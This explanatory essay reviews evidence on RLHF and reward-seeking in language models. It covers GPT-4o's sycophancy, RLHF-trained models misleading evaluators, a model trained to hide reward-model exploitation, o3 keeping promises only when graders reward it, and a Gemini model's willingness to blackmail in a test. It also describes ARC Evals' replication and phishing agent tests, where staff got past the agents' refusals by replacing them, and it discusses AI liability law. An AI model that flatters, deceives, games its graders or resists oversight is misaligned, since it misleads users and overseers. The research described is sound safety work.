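Some forum writers were more optimistic than Christiano. One noted that a simulated robot had learned a backflip from only 900 comparisons, and thought that if AI systems ever learn human values, it will be through human feedback. The backflip is weak evidence for this, because anyone watching can tell whether it worked. Another writer saw no principled difference between RLHF and any other reinforcement learning, since a person is just pressing the reward button.

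### Evidence from human feedback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users.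 It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began to reverse the update on Monday.

This is close to a textbook case of people approving of what isn't good for them. The ratings helped train the model and similar ratings helped clear it for release, so the check had much the same weakness as the training. Ryan Lowe, who had led OpenAI's early work on putting RLHF into products, called any use of thumbs-up data risky in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025). Even so, the episode doesn't show that human feedback always leads to sycophancy, since OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, but a subtler fault, or one that users couldn't recognise, might have lasted much longer.

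*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested more directly whether RLHF teaches models to mislead evaluators. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer and compared their verdicts with the correct ones. RLHF made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks. The researchers hadn't tried to make the models deceptive. Careful experts with more time would presumably catch more errors, but companies' evaluators are often in a hurry too.

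Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and hides this. This is weaker evidence, because they trained the model to behave this way so that others could practise detecting it. It shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary RLHF produces one.

### How companies train models now

Human approval is now one reward among several. In 2025, OpenAI described first training a model to imitate good responses, then applying reinforcement learning with a mixture of rewards. The model was rewarded for answers that were correct, helpful and safe, that users liked, and that followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model replaces some of the human evaluators by judging outputs against a list of written principles.

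The bigger change was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* singles out DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as the catalyst. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which learned to reason at length before answering. By October 2026, Koller was describing RLVR as the main driver of progress in reasoning models.

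Not all of a model's character comes from reinforcement learning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) trace several of Gemini's odd traits to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. These included confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Both traits seem to have come largely from the model that wrote the examples, and they often persisted after the researchers removed the examples that displayed them.

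RLVR avoids the first premise of the argument, because a program can check a sum without human approval. It also weakens the fourth premise, since a program can check some answers that few people could judge. RLHF still has a role where no program can check the answer, as with tone or personal advice. But a checking program also measures only part of what its developers want, and a model may learn to pass the checks without doing what the developers want.

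### Automatic graders and reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied that possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* how this differs from reward hacking. A model might realise that it could cheat on a programming test, but solve the problem properly because it thinks a grader would probably notice the cheating. It has sought reward without hacking, and its good behaviour depends on the grader.

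The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against someone else. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers which implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. They then measured

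$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $G$ is what the grader supposedly prefers, and $D$ is what the other party prefers. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law took the users' place.

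The team applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties stayed small. The effect extended to a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the model kept its promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more so in the late version than in the early one. To check the method, the team measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

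These results concern automatic graders, so they don't show that human feedback makes models seek reward. They also may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and found no such effect. One guess is that Olmo had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, asks why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures responsible, which the team tested on several models and training pipelines. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, offers a possible explanation of why reward-seeking might spread. In its toy model, reward-seeking can win out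 even if it starts out rare, provided training is varied enough, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, unlike a trick for one kind of programming task. A commenter pointed out that this explanation holds only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

Good behaviour may carry over too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, improved a model's results on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core results on one small open model but found much weaker effects on others, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough or the newer models had less room to improve. This is the most encouraging evidence here for training good behaviour by reward, but a model that had only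 learned what alignment graders like would also do well on such tests. Measuring the grader gap before and after this training would help to distinguish such a model from one whose behaviour had really improved.

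## Other news of the week: testing AI agents, a research bill and liability

RLHF's weaknesses matter more as models become able to act on their own, and in August 2023 few people had tried to measure how well they could do this. Mowshowitz's issue covered one such attempt, along with a bill to fund AI research and a paper on who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

### What the agents could do

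ARC Evals, then a team within Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, wanted to know how close models were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system capable of this could make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan failed. Thousands of copies might then run for years outside anyone's control, which would make it much harder to put an upper limit on the damage.

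Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Each agent was a language model connected to an ordinary program, called the scaffolding. The model writes its next action, the scaffolding carries it out on a computer, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. Three of the agents ran on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude 1.3 (Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote Claude 2). The simplest could only run commands, while the other three could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to fresh copies of themselves.

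Each agent tried 12 tasks once. The easy ones included finding a password in a file system and listing the ten most-read BBC articles. Setting up an open-source language model on a rented server was harder. The hardest were retraining a model to handle longer texts and stealing a real student's university login with a fake email. The student had agreed to take part, and staff intercepted the emails.

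The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they didn't recover when something went wrong. In the phishing test, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's site. The Claude agent had to make sure its scaffolding would always restart after a failure. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut the scaffolding down if the scaffolding had been on the same machine.

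The phishing agent also refused to continue ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Staff replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the agent usually continued. They did this because they were measuring ability rather than willingness, but it also shows how shallow the trained refusals were.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate on their own. They warned that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, or about the same models after further training. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to make it more helpful and less harmful, completed three more tasks than an earlier version. That fits Mowshowitz's worry that such training also advances capabilities, though it is one comparison on 12 tasks.

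### Whether to publish the details

Mowshowitz thought the report contained far too little detail. He worried that the team had set up some prototypes, watched them fail and reported the failures without trying hard to fix them. An agent that repeats itself in a loop, for example, should be easy to catch and interrupt. The complaint is fair, because a failed test is informative about a model only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. The team acknowledged that better scaffolding could make a large difference. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* reproduced results from the report with a separate agent, which makes a quirk of the team's own software a somewhat less likely explanation for the failures. A much better agent could still have done more.

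ARC Evals deliberately removed the full transcripts and the more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses, as it explained in *Managing risks of our own work*. The worry was that these would help others build agents. The creator of Auto-GPT, a program that lets GPT-4 pursue goals by itself, had already taken inspiration from a published description of the team's earlier tests. ARC Evals' best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk, but some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns. It therefore withheld the material and planned to share some of it privately with AI companies and policymakers.

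Christiano, a co-author of the report who had helped start the team, wanted the team to publish more. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that underestimating AI is dangerous because a company that underestimates its model may spend too little on security or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Evidence of dangerous capabilities also influences policy. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent", and that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI. He called the second figure a wild guess. He thought the harm was small partly because the people pushing AI forward fastest already know the models well, so published tests mostly inform everybody else.

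He also thought that some of the acceleration would pay for itself. If companies spend billions on larger models but neglect agents, easy improvements to agents pile up and may arrive in a rush later, when AI is more dangerous. Making those improvements now leaves fewer for later. Let $r$ be the number of days this gives back later for each day of speed-up now, and $v$ the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect of one day's speed-up is then

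$$-1 + r \times v$$

Christiano guessed that $r$ was about 0.5, and that $v$ was about 2 for technical safety research. With those numbers the gain and the loss cancel out. He was open to any $r$ from 0 to 0.9, which, with $v$ still at 2, gives anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. For policy he thought later days might be worth several times as much as current ones, and with $v$ at 4 and $r$ at 0.5 the gain is one day. The approach is reasonable, but the answer depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody has measured. Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up agents.

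Christiano also argued that agents are relatively safe as AI systems go, because they work through steps people can read and understand. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He expected companies to train agents end to end on long, complicated tasks, and saw no particular reason the steps would stay understandable. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference, probably a smaller one than RLHF had. Habryka seems to have been closer to right, since so much of the later progress came from RLVR, but the resulting models still do much of their reasoning in writing, as Christiano expected.

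Even so, Habryka guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another commenter pointed out people can accept the argument about understanding without accepting the one about agents, and Christiano agreed. A third commenter suggested asking what would have happened anyway. Carefully testing a dangerous kind of agent makes sense if users are about to build it themselves, but building a better one than they would have tried is harder to defend.

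Mowshowitz also favoured sharing capabilities information by default, with exceptions. Like Habryka, he expected agents' reasoning to become harder to follow. He wanted more detail from ARC Evals but was wary of full transcripts and of revealing too much about how evaluations work. That position seems about right for 2023, since it was more important for readers to know how hard the team had tried than to see its code.

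### How fast the agents improved

The same issue covered WebArena, a test in which agents do tasks on working copies of familiar kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. No agent had scored above 15%. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thought it more likely than not that agents would solve more than half the tasks by the end of 2024. Traders on the prediction site Manifold put the probability at 80%.

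They were right. The best score reached 57.1% in August 2024, and Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the WebArena benchmark before 2025?* (2024) resolved at that figure. People score about 78% on a sample of the tasks. Metaculus' *Will an LLM pass an ARA evaluation before 2025?* (2023) concerned the more dangerous abilities, which ARC Evals called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). It resolved "no", as its forecasters had expected.

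The scores are a little uncertain. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review failed attempts on a 165-task version of the test. They found that agents had succeeded on another 9 to 14 tasks (5.5% to 8.5%), often by giving a correct answer in the wrong format. The reviewers looked only at failures, so the audit could only raise scores. Agents still kept improving. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) reported 71.2% on the full test in January 2026. On the newer *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best agents reached 62.3% that November.

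ARC Evals left the Alignment Research Center to become an independent nonprofit, and by the end of 2023 it had changed its name to METR. It now summarises progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the team estimates these times and then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

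$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, but only 20% of those that take 108 hours. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model is reliable on tasks of that length.

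In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. METR had earlier measured a doubling every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, or a little over threefold growth each year. In its January 2026 update, METR cautioned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that the human times for 26 of its 31 longest tasks were estimates.

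Even Cotra found this pace hard to predict. Early in 2026, Cotra's middle estimate was that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. About a month later, a new Claude model reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra published a correction titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The original estimate now looks more accurate than Cotra feared, although METR has since changed its tasks.

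Models have improved less at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RLVR is hard to apply to tasks like these.

The same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* revived the argument over publication. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The main finding, as Mowshowitz summarised it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025,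 with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's access to the unpublished evidence resembles the private disclosure to auditors that Casper and colleagues had proposed. Readers have to trust METR more than they had to trust the testers in 2023, because the company under review, rather than the testers, decided what to leave out. METR did, however, have the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

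### The CREATE AI Act

In late July 2023, four members of the US House of Representatives, two from each party, introduced the CREATE AI Act. It would set up a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would oversee it, and a university, a federally funded research centre or a group of them would run it from day to day. University researchers and some small businesses with federal funding could apply for free computing time, and anyone who needed more could rent it. Congress would set its funding each year, mainly from the $1 billion a year that an earlier law had authorised for the NSF.

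Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that making AI safer and more widely beneficial requires many kinds of people to help develop and test it. Academics can't examine a large model properly if they can't afford to run it, and companies shouldn't be the only ones checking their own products.

Mowshowitz read all 26 pages and concluded, "It's a capabilities bill." He argued that most people given more resources for AI work will by default use them to make AI more capable, which intensifies the race between developers. The bill lists four purposes for the resource. One is to support testing and evaluation, which Mowshowitz welcomed. Another mentions "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI alongside innovation, and the other two are about wider access and greater research capacity. He thought extra funding would do more good than harm only if it focused much more tightly on safety.

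Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about the text of the bill. Some safety researchers will benefit, but that doesn't make it a safety bill, and nothing in the summary reserves computing time for them. But his fear of a faster race seems overstated. A researcher with a modest allocation can test or adapt an existing model but can't train a rival to GPT-4, and the leading companies already had far more computing power than any university. The effect on the race was probably small, while even a little extra testing could be valuable because there was so little of it.

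Congress didn't pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025, but the research resource began without it. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 called for a pilot, and the NSF launched one in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and a group of companies and nonprofits that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the first 35 projects studied the safety and security of language models, but many used AI in other sciences, so each side can cite projects that support its view. Two of the bill's original sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, reintroduced it in March 2025. The Trump administration's AI plan that July also backed the resource, and the NSF then started looking for an organisation to run it more permanently.

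### Who pays when AI does harm

Product liability law decides when the maker of a product has to pay for the harm it causes. In most cases, the product must be defective, and a defect is hard to define for an AI system that everyone knows will sometimes fail. Miriam Buiten's *Product Liability for Defective AI*, which Mowshowitz discussed, compares two tests. Under the risk-utility test, which US courts mostly use for design defects, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks. Under the consumer-expectation test, it is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Buiten preferred the risk-utility test for AI, while the EU had proposed to keep the consumer-expectation test.

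Suppose a company has sold 100,000 household robots that cook. Each year they cause 20 kitchen fires that do an average of $100,000 of damage each, or $2 million in all. A heat sensor would prevent 90% of the fires, avoiding $1.8 million of damage. If the sensors cost $15 per robot each year to fit and maintain, or $1.5 million in all, they are worth having, and a robot without one is defective under the risk-utility test. If they cost $25 per robot, or $2.5 million, they aren't worth having, so a robot without one isn't defective and the owners bear the losses.

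Under the consumer-expectation test, the price of the sensor matters much less. People probably expect a cooking robot not to burn the house down, so it would be defective at either price. But if the company had clearly warned owners never to leave the robot cooking unattended, a court might decide that they had no right to expect more.

Mowshowitz had little faith in courts to judge, after an accident, whether a safer design would have been worth the cost. He somewhat liked the consumer-expectation test but strongly favoured extensive strict liability, under which the company pays for the damage whether or not it could have done better. The robot's maker would still fit the $15 sensor, since $1.5 million plus the remaining $200,000 of damage is less than $2 million. It wouldn't fit the $25 one, but it would have to pay for the fires, which would add about $20 a year to the price of each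 robot. If customers won't pay that much, the robot does more harm than it is worth.

The usual objection is that customers who know they will be compensated have less reason to be careful. Buiten's paper therefore assigns liability for misuse to the user, unless the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it at low cost. Mowshowitz replied that this can't work when the harm is very large and falls on strangers. Someone who uses an AI system to make a biological weapon could never pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter them in proportion to it. In his view, a company that can afford neither to prevent such harm nor to pay for it shouldn't sell the product.

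This is a strong argument against relying on users, but it also exposes a weakness in strict liability. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A company that cares only about money would spend no more than that on prevention. Mowshowitz saw this problem and wanted companies to buy insurance, though he doubted that even the firms that insure insurers could cover the worst cases. Strict liability could also deter too much. The economist Robin Hanson remarked that if anything could kill AI, it would be lawyers. A company seldom captures all the benefits of a useful product, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may abandon something worth having.

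The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and keeps a version of the consumer-expectation test. If a robot burns down a house, the victim has to prove that the robot was defective and caused the fire, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the victim to realistically prove a defect, a court can presume one. The directive still falls short of what Mowshowitz wanted, because a company generally isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That could be a large exception for AI systems that even their developers don't fully understand.

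The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, the people Mowshowitz was most concerned about. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, the draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could help with harms too large for any company to pay for afterwards.
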